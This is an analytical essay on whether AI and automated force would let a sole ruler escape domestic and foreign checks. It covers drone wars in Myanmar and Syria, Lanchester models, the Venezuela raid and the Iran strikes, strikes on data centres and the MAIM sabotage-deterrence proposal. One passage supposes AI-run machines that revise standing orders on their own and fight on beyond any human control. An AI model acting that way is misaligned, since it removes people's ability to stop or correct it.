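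Other things also helped the army recover. China brokered ceasefires with one of the main rebel armies, which gave back the town of Lashio in April 2025. Air strikes reached their highest level since the coup. More than 60,000 conscripts refilled the ranks, and insurgents told the BBC that these recruits, though inexperienced, had helped to turn the war. Morale in the army was poor, but the chain of command never broke down, according to the BBC's *Myanmar's army is taking back territory with relentless air strikes*. The recovery is therefore weaker evidence of what drones can do by themselves than of what a government can do with money, a friendly neighbour and the power to conscript.

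By early 2026 Myanmar's army was carrying out most of the drone attacks. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* counted 55 drone-strike events in the first eight weeks of the year, 40 of them by the army. Of those 40, 26 targeted civilians, camps for displaced people, hospitals or schools.

The rebels have since found some ways to counter the junta's drones. In September 2026 the Arakan Army, one of the strongest rebel forces, used electronic warfare to bring down junta drones carrying food and ammunition to a besieged air-defence base, according to Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region*. That November the junta's army began using attack drones near the Thai border after heavy infantry losses, resistance officials told Karen News in *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of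 Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (2026). Thailand had also complained about stray artillery rounds. The junta was replacing infantry with drones on a small scale, although a person still steered each one by live video.

### Drones and the fall of Assad

Syrian rebels used drones in the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad, whose government had survived 13 years of war. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group that ruled much of Idlib province in the north-west, led the offensive, which began on 27 November 2024. The group's drone unit scouted positions and attacked vehicles and officers behind the front. Aleppo fell within days, and on 8 December the rebels entered Damascus and Assad fled to Moscow.

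Assad's army was unwilling to fight, and that explains more of this than the drones do. Its conscripts earned very little, and many took off their uniforms and went home as the rebels approached. Assad ordered a 50 per cent pay rise for career soldiers on 4 December, too late to help. The regime's patron states (foreign governments that keep a regime in power with money, trade, arms or troops) did not rescue it. Russian aircraft and Iranian-backed militias had saved Assad in the previous decade, but by late 2024 Russia was tied down in Ukraine and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for Assad. Iran pulled its people out.

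The timing supports this explanation. Syrian rebels had used armed drones for years, yet the front line had barely moved since 2020. Their drones and training had improved by 2024, but drones could hardly have destroyed Assad's whole army in 12 days. More likely, they sped up a collapse by killing officers and making soldiers believe the fight was lost.

Rebels in both Syria and Myanmar had cheap drones. Myanmar's army kept its chain of command and its Chinese backing, and it recovered. Assad's army lost the will to fight just as its foreign patrons withdrew. A ruler with automated force would not depend on soldiers who might stop fighting when their pay ran out. But a ruler who had to import the machines or their parts would still be vulnerable to losing foreign support.

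### Why opponents must gather, and why surveillance stops them

A simple model shows what rebels with poor machines would need in order to beat a state with good ones. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, developed it during the First World War. Suppose the state has S machines and the rebels have R. Each state machine destroys rebel machines at a rate s, and each rebel machine destroys state machines at a rate r. Then:

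dR/dt = −sS and dS/dt = −rR

It follows that rR² − sS² stays constant throughout the battle. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, which gives Lanchester's square law its name. The stronger side wins, and the difference in strength determines how much of its force survives.

Let the state have 1,000 machines with an effectiveness of 1, and the rebels 3,000 machines that are each one-fifth as effective.

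| How the rebels fight | Total rebel strength | State strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 together | 0.2 × 3,000² = 1.8 million | 1 million | 2,000 rebel machines survive |
| Two groups of 1,500, one after the other | 2 × 0.2 × 1,500² = 0.9 million | 1 million | 316 state machines survive |
| Three groups of 1,000, one after another | 3 × 0.2 × 1,000² = 0.6 million | 1 million | 632 state machines survive |

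The rebels have the same number of machines in every case. If they fight together, they win easily. If the state catches them in three separate groups, it wins, with 894 machines left after the first fight, 775 after the second and 632 after the third. The state also wins if the rebels are split into two equal groups.

Under the square law, a large number of weak machines can beat a smaller number of better ones if they fight together. If each state machine were 100 times as effective as a rebel one, the rebels would need only a little over ten times as many machines to win. So even a state with much better machines would have good reason to stop its opponents from gathering, and surveillance is most useful to it for this purpose. The false alarms that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe arise when a system searches a large population for a few dissidents. Thousands of people or machines converging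 on one place are easier to detect.

China has already used software to stop people from gathering. In 2022, local officials in Henan province reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings, Anastasopoulos and Lian write. That November, protests against lockdowns still broke out in several cities at once, and the authorities struggled to contain them with a system designed to identify individuals. Unarmed crowds can form out of shared anger with little planning, but assembling 3,000 armed drones takes a lot of it, so surveillance may hinder armed rebels more than protesters.

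Lanchester's model leaves out most of what decides real wars. Nobody in it retreats, surrenders, hides or receives reinforcements, and every machine can reach every enemy. The model also fits weapons that keep firing better than drones that destroy themselves along with their targets. If both sides fire blindly into an area instead of aiming at targets they can see, a side's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by its numbers, not by their square. The state then wins with 400 machines left whether the rebels fight together or apart, so they lose nothing by scattering. Guerrillas usually avoid pitched battles and try to make a country not worth holding. That strategy has worked against foreign armies that could go home, but a sole ruler has nowhere else to go and may not see the loss of machines as politically damaging.

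### Do open-weight models even the odds?

A ruler could order an AI company to cut off the opposition's accounts. The opposition could avoid this by using open-weight models. Developers publish the trained parameters of these models, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

Chenoweth thinks movements should use AI to identify supporters of a regime who might abandon it, spot signs of infiltration, draft legal documents and test plans before anyone risks arrest. During a Russian election in 2018, one group wrote software that scanned polling-station footage and found hundreds of instances of ballot stuffing. None of this requires the best AI. Software that guides a drone to its target can also be small enough to run on board, which makes the drone much harder to jam.

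The gap between the state's AI and the opposition's matters more for tasks where the two compete directly, such as hacking and defending networks. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the frontier. A lag of a few months would matter far more if progress sped up, and unreleased models could make the true gap wider. If the Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, the opposition would be left with copies that fell further behind every month.

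The hardware is a more immediate obstacle. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2025, has a trillion parameters. At one byte each, these take up 1,000 gigabytes of memory, about 30 times what a high-end gaming graphics card holds. Compression can cut that by half or more, with some loss of quality, but running such a model at full size takes a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. An exile group or a wealthy rebel army could afford one and run it abroad, though its members could use it only while they had an internet connection. Most local groups would have to use smaller models that fit on a laptop.

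The ruler can download the same open-weight models as the opposition, and has more chips to run them on. A state with 1,000 times as much computing power can run roughly 1,000 times as many copies of a model to read messages, watch cameras or pilot machines. Open-weight models therefore guarantee the opposition some AI, but not AI equal to the state's. They also help rulers who could never have built such systems themselves. Feldstein and Joshi (2026) observe in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* that only a few repressive states, led by China, made much use of AI in 2021, and that falling costs have since brought it within reach of much weaker governments. They also credit protesters using smartphones and social media with forcing out the leaders of Nepal and Bangladesh, but those governments still depended on human police and soldiers.

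## Would foreign armies intervene, and would it work?

Surveillance can keep rebels from massing enough machines to beat the state's, but it can't stop a foreign government from doing so, because that government builds and assembles its forces on its own soil. Yet foreign governments leave most dictators alone, sometimes because they would lose and often because they see too little to gain. Intervention requires both will and ability, and automation affects the two differently.

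### Why governments decide to remove a foreign ruler

Governments usually intervene out of fear. O'Rourke, a political scientist who studied American attempts to overthrow governments during the Cold War, attributes them more to national security than to ideology or business interests. *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of O'Rourke's book, describes the theory. Under this theory, a government may want to turn a hostile state into a quieter one, head off a future threat, or keep its dominance over a weaker country. It acts only if the two states have long disagreed over policy and the target country contains a plausible replacement for the regime.

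A sole ruler who has killed, jailed or exiled every possible successor could be safer from intervention, because foreign governments would have nobody to install. Grauer doubts that changing leaders would help an intervener at all, since a new leader faces the same neighbours and pressures as the old one. This argument is weaker where one person decides everything, because replacing that person could change every policy.

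Governments that intervene usually have mixed motives. Before the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, American officials spoke of drugs and illegal immigration. *A Guide to Maduro's Capture and Venezuela's Uncertain Future* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) reports that nearly eight million people had left Venezuela since 2014. It also quotes the economist Brad Setser, who thinks President Trump was mainly concerned with American access to the country's oil. The drugs argument was the weakest of these, since only about 8 per cent of the cocaine bound for the United States passes through Venezuela, according to Downes and O'Rourke's *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela* (October 2025). Ideology has mattered too, as when American troops removed a Marxist regime from Grenada in 1983.

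The main restraint on foreign intervention is the burden of an invasion. Invading Venezuela would have taken at least 50,000 troops, by an estimate Downes and O'Rourke cite, and in a September 2025 poll 62 per cent of Americans opposed an invasion. International law forbids attacking another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's backing. The United States attacked anyway, but with a raid instead of an invasion, so the burden of invading seems to have restrained it more than the law did.

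Tanzania's removal of Idi Amin, Uganda's dictator, shows that a foreign army may not intervene until its own country is attacked. Amin had killed Ugandans in enormous numbers since 1971 without any foreign army coming to remove him, and African governments mostly held to the principle of not interfering in one another's affairs. In October 1978 his troops invaded north-western Tanzania, and he announced that he was annexing the territory they had taken. Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's president, responded within weeks. His army drove the invaders out, then advanced into Uganda with Ugandan exiles. Kampala fell in April 1979 and Amin fled to Libya. Uganda had three short-lived governments over the next 20 months, then a disputed election and a civil war that lasted until 1986.

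### Patrons who send troops

Foreign armies can also save a ruler, though the soldiers Libya sent to defend Amin failed. Patron states have done better where the opponents were lightly armed. In January 2022 a Russian-led force of about 2,500 went to Kazakhstan during violent unrest and guarded important buildings, which freed the country's own forces to put down the protests. Russian aircraft helped keep Assad in power in Syria for years.

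Like machines, a patron's soldiers are useful to a dictator because they have no relatives in the crowd and no prospect of taking power themselves. Maduro's bodyguards included Cuban special forces, 32 of whom died in the American raid, according to *Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. China and Russia, his larger allies, condemned the operation but did not fight. China had lent Venezuela more than $60 billion, and a Chinese envoy met Maduro hours before his capture, CSIS's *Maduro Captured* reports.

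Automation might make patrons more willing to help. A government that would not risk its soldiers for a distant ally might lend a few thousand drones. But if it also kept the power to command them, the ruler would depend on that government instead of his own generals, and it could use the drones to remove him from abroad.

### What earlier interventions achieved

Covert attempts at regime change usually fail. O'Rourke used archives and newly declassified documents to list American attempts between 1947 and 1989, and found 64 covert and six overt ones. Rovner and colleagues report that only 39 per cent of the covert attempts, or about 25, replaced the targeted leader. They were most likely to succeed against weak states that were both democracies and American allies, a description that a state run by automated force is unlikely to fit. Downes and O'Rourke report that backing armed dissidents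 worked in only about a tenth of cases. Coups succeeded more often, but they need officers who will turn on the ruler, and a sole ruler might have no officers.

Open force is more likely to work, though its success depends heavily on the method. Threats alone have removed leaders only in very small or nearly defenceless states, such as the Baltic republics that Stalin threatened in 1940. Downes and O'Rourke wrote in October 2025 that the United States had never ousted a foreign leader with airpower alone. They argued that leaders are hard to find and hit, armies rarely mutiny while a foreigner is bombing them, and civilians sheltering from bombs can't easily organise a revolt.

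Removing a ruler is often easier than dealing with what follows. Alexander Downes's book *Catastrophic Success* uses statistical comparisons and case studies to examine 120 regime changes that foreigners imposed between 1816 and 2008. According to Ray's review, Downes separates interventions that removed only the leader from those that also built new institutions or restored an earlier regime. Removing only the leader was particularly likely to end in civil war, another violent change of leader, or conflict with the intervener. The danger was greater when the target's army fell apart. Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work* reports that more than 40 per cent of all the target states had a civil war within ten years. Downes and O'Rourke found that nearly half of foreign-imposed leaders later lost power by force.

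Downes's sample includes only cases in which the ruler fell, so it can show what happened afterward but not how likely an intervention is to topple a ruler. Foreigners also tend to intervene in countries that are already unstable, so some of the civil wars that followed might have happened anyway. Ray criticizes Downes's choice of factors to hold constant. If regime change wrecks an economy and the wrecked economy causes a civil war, holding the economy constant hides part of the damage.

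Interveners don't reliably get a friendlier government either. Downes and O'Rourke (2016), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, analysed a dataset of regime changes along with the wars in Congo, and found that imposing a government damages relations between the two states more often than it improves them. The new leader has to please both a foreign sponsor and the people at home, who want different things. Leaders who defy their own people risk overthrow, and leaders who defy the sponsor come into conflict with it.

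Killing a ruler has a somewhat better record, at least by one measure. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken's *Hit or Miss?* (2009) covers 298 assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. Countries where someone tries to kill the leader differ from countries where nobody does, so the paper compares successful attempts with serious ones that failed. Luck largely decides which attempts succeed, which makes this close to a natural experiment. A move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. The assassination of a democratic leader had no such effect.

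Thirteen percentage points is a large effect for one assassination, but most autocracies still remained autocracies. Most of the assassins were also not foreign armies, and a foreign attack can rally people behind the regime. Natural deaths change even less. In *When Dictators Die*, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz (2016) found that the regime survived in 92 per cent of the 79 cases where a dictator died in office between 1946 and 2014.

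### Venezuela: a captured president and a surviving regime

The American operation of 3 January 2026 was a raid to seize one man, Nicolás Maduro. More than 200 special forces troops entered Caracas by helicopter, supported by about 150 aircraft. Months of intelligence work, some of it by people on the ground, had established his daily routine. According to CSIS, which reconstructed the attack from satellite images, American forces disrupted Venezuelan communications electronically and destroyed enough air defences to open a corridor, leaving many others untouched. At Fort Tiuna, the army's main base, they wrecked the depot of a mechanised unit that could have overrun the lightly armed raiders. They captured Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, and flew them out. About 75 people died, including at least two civilians, but no Americans.

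The raiders spared the army's headquarters, its barracks and the navy's ships. CSIS suggests that Washington may already have decided to work through the existing regime and wanted the armed forces intact to keep order. In its analysis on the day of the raid, CSIS also thought it highly likely that several insiders had helped, either for the $50 million reward or for a comfortable exile.

Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. The defence and interior ministers, Vladimir Padrino López and Diosdado Cabello, stayed in office at first. The law called for an election within 30 days, but none took place. American intelligence assessments suggested that regime loyalists would keep the country more stable in the short run than the opposition leader, María Corina Machado, according to War on the Rocks (2026), a national security publication. The United States kept up a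 partial blockade, threatened further strikes and announced that it would oversee the sale of Venezuela's oil indefinitely. Trump warned that Rodríguez could fare worse than Maduro. Elliott Abrams, a former American envoy to Venezuela, told CFR he expected the regime to meet Trump's demands, especially over oil, and go on running the country.

Eleven months later Abrams looks largely right. Machado is back in Venezuela, and her return has made an election more urgent, as La República's *El líder venezolano se compromete a celebrar elecciones mientras Machado ejerce presión* (2026) reported in late October. Washington wants a renewed electoral council to begin a six-month process leading to a presidential vote, according to Infobae's *El chavismo y la oposición prevén cerrar este viernes en Caracas* (2026). A fourth round of talks between the government and the opposition closed on 23 November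 with eight points on party and media law but no election date, and the next begins on 10 December (Silva, 2026, *Venezuela Talks Still Lack an Election Date*). Machado and Rodríguez are already campaigning. She presented a plan for government at the start of December, and Rodríguez responded the next day with an economic programme, according to Infobae's *Machado y Rodríguez se lanzan en campaña para unas elecciones* (2026). Machado wants the vote in 2027. Rodríguez has promised one but set no date, and the American roadmap puts changes to the supreme court and the electoral body first, as Martinez (2026) reports in *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date*.

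Downes and O'Rourke had expected an attempt to remove Maduro to end badly. They considered covert action, threats, bombing and invasion, but not a raid that would seize the president and leave the rest of his government in place. They were right to doubt that force would quickly bring democracy. The civil war they feared has not followed so far, probably because the government that employed the army and the militias survived. Threats also worked better on Rodríguez than on Maduro, since Rodríguez had just seen one carried out.

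### Iran: a dead supreme leader and a stronger Guard

Iran's government survived the uprising of January 2026 by shooting thousands of protesters. Reason (2026) describes the mood after Maduro's capture as intoxicating, and argues that the protests seemed to some in Washington to offer a chance of another quick victory. On 28 February the United States and Israel began air strikes that killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989.

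The attackers' aims were unclear from the start. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that nobody could say what regime change in Iran would mean, although the economy was in ruins and dissent was still strong. Trump at first spoke of changing the regime, but within two days Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, denied that this was a regime-change war, DW reported.

Iran's Islamic Republic has outlasted the attack. Under its constitution, a council of three officials takes over when the supreme leader dies, and an assembly of 88 clerics then chooses a successor. In March the assembly chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba. The Revolutionary Guard, a military force separate from the regular army and with large business interests, gained power in the succession. A new leader with little public standing needs armed supporters, and a war makes them harder to refuse.

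Events in Iran partly contradicted what Downes and O'Rourke had written four months earlier, because aircraft and missiles did find and kill a head of state. But they correctly predicted that the army would not mutiny and that the public would not overthrow the government under bombardment. Global Issues' *Regime Change* (2026) cites Iran and Venezuela as evidence that removing leaders is not enough.

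One official told Politico, as quoted in Reason, that Washington had hoped an oil blockade and clear victories in Venezuela and Iran would frighten Cuba's leaders into a deal. After the setbacks in Iran, the administration was considering an attack on Cuba instead. Decapitation (killing or capturing a ruler to defeat or change the regime) can intimidate other governments when it succeeds, but when it fails they learn to prepare a successor.

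### What would happen to the machines when the ruler died?

Selectorate theory helps explain why both regimes survived. The generals, ministers and clerics in the winning coalitions had positions and incomes that depended on the system, so they needed a new ruler quickly and agreed on one. A sole ruler who had replaced his coalition with machines would leave nobody with both a reason to continue the regime and the means to do it, because the people who might have betrayed him were also the people who might have succeeded him.

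That could make killing the ruler far more effective than it was in Tehran. But the ruler might be harder to find. The raid on Caracas relied on people who knew Maduro's habits and probably on some who betrayed him, and a ruler surrounded by machines has few human companions to bribe.

What happens after the ruler's death depends on the system's design. In the simplest design, the machines stop. They might need a new order from the ruler every week and return to their depots without it. Such a ruler would be safest from rivals at home, who would inherit nothing from the murder, but most exposed to foreign governments, which could end the regime with one missile. The country would then have no police, so a foreign power that wanted order would have to supply it. The Americans avoided having to do this in Venezuela by leaving Maduro's forces alone.

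Alternatively, control could pass to whoever holds the right credentials, such as passwords, cryptographic keys or a registered fingerprint. Killing the ruler would then start a race among relatives, engineers and foreign intelligence services to obtain these credentials. The ruler could choose an heir in advance, but an heir who already has the keys gains from the ruler's death. Monarchs have faced this danger for centuries, and political scientists call it the crown-prince problem.

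Cryptography offers a partial solution called secret sharing, which splits a key among several people so that any group of a chosen size can reconstruct it, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. For example, five people might hold shares, each with an 80 per cent chance of surviving the strike that kills the ruler.

| Shares needed to command the machines | Chance that enough holders survive | Holders who must conspire to take over |
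|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 1 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 2 |
| 3 | 94.2% | 3 |
| 4 | 73.7% | 4 |
| 5 | 32.8% | 5 |

A low threshold makes succession almost certain but lets one or two people seize the machines. Raising it protects the ruler from conspiracy, but the regime then probably dies with him. Requiring three shares may be a sensible compromise, but it again gives the ruler a small winning coalition that he must keep content. He could make the shares work only after his death, but the holders would then have a reason to kill him or to make the machines register him as dead. The percentages also apply only if the five holders live and travel separately, since one bomb at a family wedding could kill them all.

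A third design would have the machines carry on under standing orders, perhaps to keep enforcing the old laws or to attack whoever killed the ruler. Simple orders would soon go out of date, because nobody could revise them when the machines met something new. Advanced AI might revise them itself to pursue the dead ruler's goals, as Forethought suggests, and the regime might then never end on its own. Foreign governments would have nobody to negotiate with. A human army can surrender after its leader dies, but these machines would fight until somebody destroyed them or found a way to switch them off.

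Standing orders deter an attacker only if the attacker knows about them and believes they will work. Let q be a foreign government's estimate of the chance that the force stops when the ruler dies. Let G be its gain if that happens, L its loss if the machines fight on, and c the cost of the strike. A strike is worth making when

q > (L + c) ÷ (G + L)

If G is 10, L is 10 and c is 1, the government should strike when it is more than 55 per cent sure that the machines will stop. If L, the loss from a continued war, is 90 instead, it needs to be more than 91 per cent sure. A reasonable suspicion that the machines would fight on can therefore be enough to deter a strike, provided that they could do serious damage abroad. A ruler with nuclear weapons could make the possible loss enormous.

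A ruler could tell the world that the machines will avenge him while secretly programming them to stop if he dies. This bluff would be easy to make, because nobody can test the arrangement without killing him. Foreign governments know this, and one that was confident in its spies or hackers might act despite the threat. The worst outcome for everyone would be a ruler who built a real system of revenge and kept it secret, since it would deter nobody and would still retaliate if he were killed.

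### Could a foreign army beat the machines?

A force that can terrify civilians may do badly against another army. Policing requires large numbers of machines with cameras and light weapons spread across every town, while defending a country requires air defences, long-range missiles and protection against jamming. Venezuela's armed forces stood by Maduro in 2019 and after he suppressed the result of the 2024 election. But in January 2026 they left air-defence batteries in the open without camouflage and reacted to the raid too late. CSIS blames these failures on years of neglect, corruption, low morale and promotion through connections.

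Automation would fix some of these faults. Machines don't sell their fuel or lose morale, and a well-designed system would hide its missile launchers every night. But machines would be more vulnerable to other kinds of attack, such as jamming. American jamming left Venezuelan commanders unable to respond in time, and losing communications would do even more harm to a force that waited for orders from one person. Machines that could act without orders would avoid this problem, but the ruler would have to trust them to decide when to shoot.

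Policing a country also weakens its defence, because under Lanchester's square law a force loses much of its strength when it is spread out. Suppose the ruler has 1,000 machines and an invader has 400 of the same quality.

- If the ruler's machines fight together, their strength is 1,000², or 1 million, against 400², or 160,000. The ruler wins easily and has 917 machines left.
- If the ruler has posted 100 machines in each of ten cities, the invader can attack the cities one at a time. Each fight costs the invader 100², or 10,000, of its strength, so it takes all ten cities and has 245 machines left.

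The ruler would try to bring the machines together when the invasion began, and the invader would try to prevent that by destroying bridges, airfields and communications. If the ruler succeeded, the machines would leave the cities, and people there would be free to revolt. The surveillance that had kept rebels apart would be of little use without machines nearby to act on it. Foreign armies and domestic opponents are therefore much more dangerous to the ruler together than separately, as Amin found when Ugandan exiles marched with the Tanzanians.

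The quality of the machines matters as well as their number. If the invader's machines were ten times as effective, 400 of them would beat the ruler's 1,000, even if the ruler's machines all fought together. A dictator who buys last year's drones abroad could easily face a gap like that against a leading military power. A sole ruler of the United States or China would have the better machines, and no foreign army could expect to march on the capital. Foreign armies are therefore the strongest check on rulers of small and medium-sized states, provided some stronger state cares enough to intervene.

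A foreign army that wins the war still has to govern the country. Downes and O'Rourke point out that the United States failed to control Iraq in 2003 with more than 150,000 troops, although Iraq is half the size of Venezuela. An invader with automated force might manage with far fewer people. It could also capture the old ruler's credentials and take over the machines already in place. That would avoid the collapse of order that so often leads to civil war, as well as the usual problem of local leaders who stop obeying the intervener. But the population would still live under the same machines, now controlled by a foreign power. Nothing in the record of regime change suggests that interveners would promptly hand such a force over to an elected government.

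### Starting a war that kills no soldiers

Governments that can fight without losing soldiers may be more willing to fight. Most Americans told pollsters they opposed invading Venezuela, and the administration chose an operation in which no Americans died. An all-machine force would have lowered the political risk further, because no Americans could have been captured if the raid had failed. This could make foreign intervention a more common check on dictators. It would also make it easier to intervene against governments that don't deserve it, including elected ones.

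A war that puts few soldiers at risk can still endanger the country that intervenes. A ruler who expects a raid has good reason to strike first, disperse the machines, or let them fire without human approval. A war between two automated forces could therefore begin by mistake and move faster than either government could follow. It would harm civilians even if no soldier on either side died.

A sole ruler would face the same temptation to attack, with fewer restraints. There would be no bereaved families to placate and no general to warn that the army wasn't ready. Amin invaded Tanzania with a human army and lost his country within six months. A ruler who could raid a neighbour without losing any soldiers might do it more often, and each raid would give foreign governments a motive to intervene, which repression at home rarely does.

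## Could foreign states disable the AI systems the regime depends on?

A foreign government unwilling to send an army might still attack the AI that runs a ruler's machines. Unlike a decapitation strike, this would not require finding the ruler. Automated forces depend on data centres, electricity, communications and software, and damage to any of these could stop many machines at once. Human armies are less exposed to this kind of attack because soldiers can forage, improvise and keep fighting after losing their headquarters, and a foreign state cannot shut down thousands of them remotely.

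### What automation exposes to attack

Data centres hold the chips that analyse surveillance footage, plan operations and train new versions of the software. They use so much electricity that cutting a data centre's power supply can stop it as surely as bombing it. Communications links carry orders and camera feeds between the data centres and the machines. A drone with enough computing power on board can work without those links for a while, but it acts on old orders and information.

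Destroying data centres would not destroy the AI. A model as large as Kimi K2 fits on a single hard drive, so a regime could keep copies in dozens of safes. To stop the regime from using it, an attacker would have to destroy the chips that run it. The ruler would decide who got the remaining computing capacity, and hospitals, banks and factories would lose their share before the police did. If policing used 10 per cent of the country's capacity, the police would run short only after an attacker had destroyed more than 90 per cent.

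Shared software is a different kind of weakness, because a hacker who finds one serious flaw could stop or capture every machine that has it. Buying from several suppliers, which Forethought recommends to protect against hidden loyalties, would also reduce this danger if the suppliers wrote their systems independently. Suppose each system runs an equal share of the machines, and a foreign agency has a one-in-five chance of finding a usable flaw in any one system.

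| Independent systems | Chance of losing every machine | Chance of losing at least some |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 49% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

In every row, the ruler loses a fifth of the machines on average. Using a variety of systems almost rules out a total loss but makes a partial one likely, and a partial loss could still be fatal if the attacker turned the captured machines on the rest. Several systems also need several teams of engineers, and a sole ruler has good reason to want as few engineers as possible. The benefit of variety would be smaller than the table shows, because programs from different suppliers often contain the same components.

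### Data centres in the Gulf war

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. No country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime before, according to Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026). AWS reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting, in a statement quoted in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the attacks and said the centres supported American military and intelligence networks.

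It is less clear whether Iran meant to hit a third AWS site, in Bahrain. Amazon said debris from a nearby strike had damaged it, according to Desmarais (2026), but Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack was deliberate. The American military uses AWS for some of its work, including running Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks. When Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) appeared on 9 March, it was not known whether the strikes had disrupted any of that work.

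The damage to the sites was lasting. AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres far enough apart that one failure should not spread. The March strikes impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in September AWS announced it could not recover data held only in one of those zones, or in Bahrain, where several zones had been damaged. Abuwasel had counted only one impaired zone in Bahrain in March. A later attack may explain the difference. W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reported that the Revolutionary Guard claimed in July to have destroyed the Bahrain centre with missiles, but that AWS's public status page did not confirm it.

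Most customers nevertheless recovered by restoring backups in other regions or copying data they could still reach, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). So drones from a much weaker power permanently disabled sites belonging to the world's largest cloud company, but did far less lasting harm to the organisations that used them. A ruler whose data centres were all in one small country would have nowhere to move their AI systems, unless a patron state lent computing power and accepted the risk of being bombed for it. The United States or China could lose several sites and still keep their systems running.

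Iran's own data centres came under attack too. An American-Israeli strike hit one at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran that supported the country's AI infrastructure, according to Caspian Post's *AI Infrastructure in Tehran Hit by US-Israeli Stikes*. Another strike hit a data centre of Bank Sepah, which reportedly pays the army and the Revolutionary Guard (W.Media's *Bank data center targetted in Iran* (2026)). Iran's government survived, but its enforcers were people, who can work for some weeks without pay. A robot guard that needed a data centre might stop within minutes of losing it.

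### AI that breaks into networks

Hacking is cheaper than bombing and easier to deny. According to Asia Times, Ukrainian hackers destroyed data in a data centre linked to the Russian military in 2024. Since then, AI developers have built models that are strong at hacking, such as Anthropic's Mythos. A foreign agency could run many copies of such a model at once to search a regime's networks for flaws.

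A foreign state that finds a flaw in the regime's AI systems may still be unable to exploit it from abroad, because parts of a military network may have no connection to the internet. An intruder also has to stay inside the network while capable defenders, human or AI, try to remove it. An AI model that can get through a static defence may still fail when defenders respond to its attack.

The regime's engineers could also use such AI for defence, having it find and repair flaws in their own software before anyone else found them. They would have the source code, which an outsider might lack, and could redesign the whole network if necessary. But an attacker may need to find only one flaw that the engineers missed.

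Much depends on which state has the better AI model. A middling autocracy that defended itself with last year's AI could be almost helpless against a leading power. A sole ruler who governed the leading power would have the advantage over foreign states.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought whose members expect the first holder of sufficiently advanced AI to be able to neutralise its opponents' defences easily, perhaps by using cyberattacks to disable their means of retaliation. Even a more modest lead would let a ruler respond to sabotage by attacking power grids and hospitals abroad. A sole ruler may not have to answer to people who lose their electricity, as elected governments do.

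### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for using sabotage as a check is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published it in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. The proposal concerns superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The fear is that a country that alone had such AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

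1. A state concludes that a rival's AI project might give the rival such an advantage, and that it cannot rely on promises not to use it.
2. It watches the project, at first through spies and later perhaps through agreed inspections. The main warning sign is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research with no people involved.
3. It tells the rival what would provoke an attack and how later attacks would grow more severe.
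4. If the rival continues, it sabotages the project before the project succeeds. It begins with covert interference, moves on to open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres, and may finally attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.
5. Each side expects this from the other, so neither makes a bid for dominance, and both may accept inspections they would otherwise have refused.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, but it threatens to stop a project before it is finished rather than to take revenge after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubted that victims could reliably identify and punish an attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on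 retaliation, because sabotage that nobody can trace still stops the project and the prospect of it still deters.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Critics doubt that states could agree on when to attack. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for MIRI, an organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence, David Abecassis argues that AI research will be automated smoothly, so a government could approach the threshold in steps too small to justify an attack. A model built to write ordinary software may also be good at AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need exact thresholds. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threat by taking down the power grid. The comparison is imperfect because a company can automate its research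 unnoticed, while everyone would notice a national blackout.

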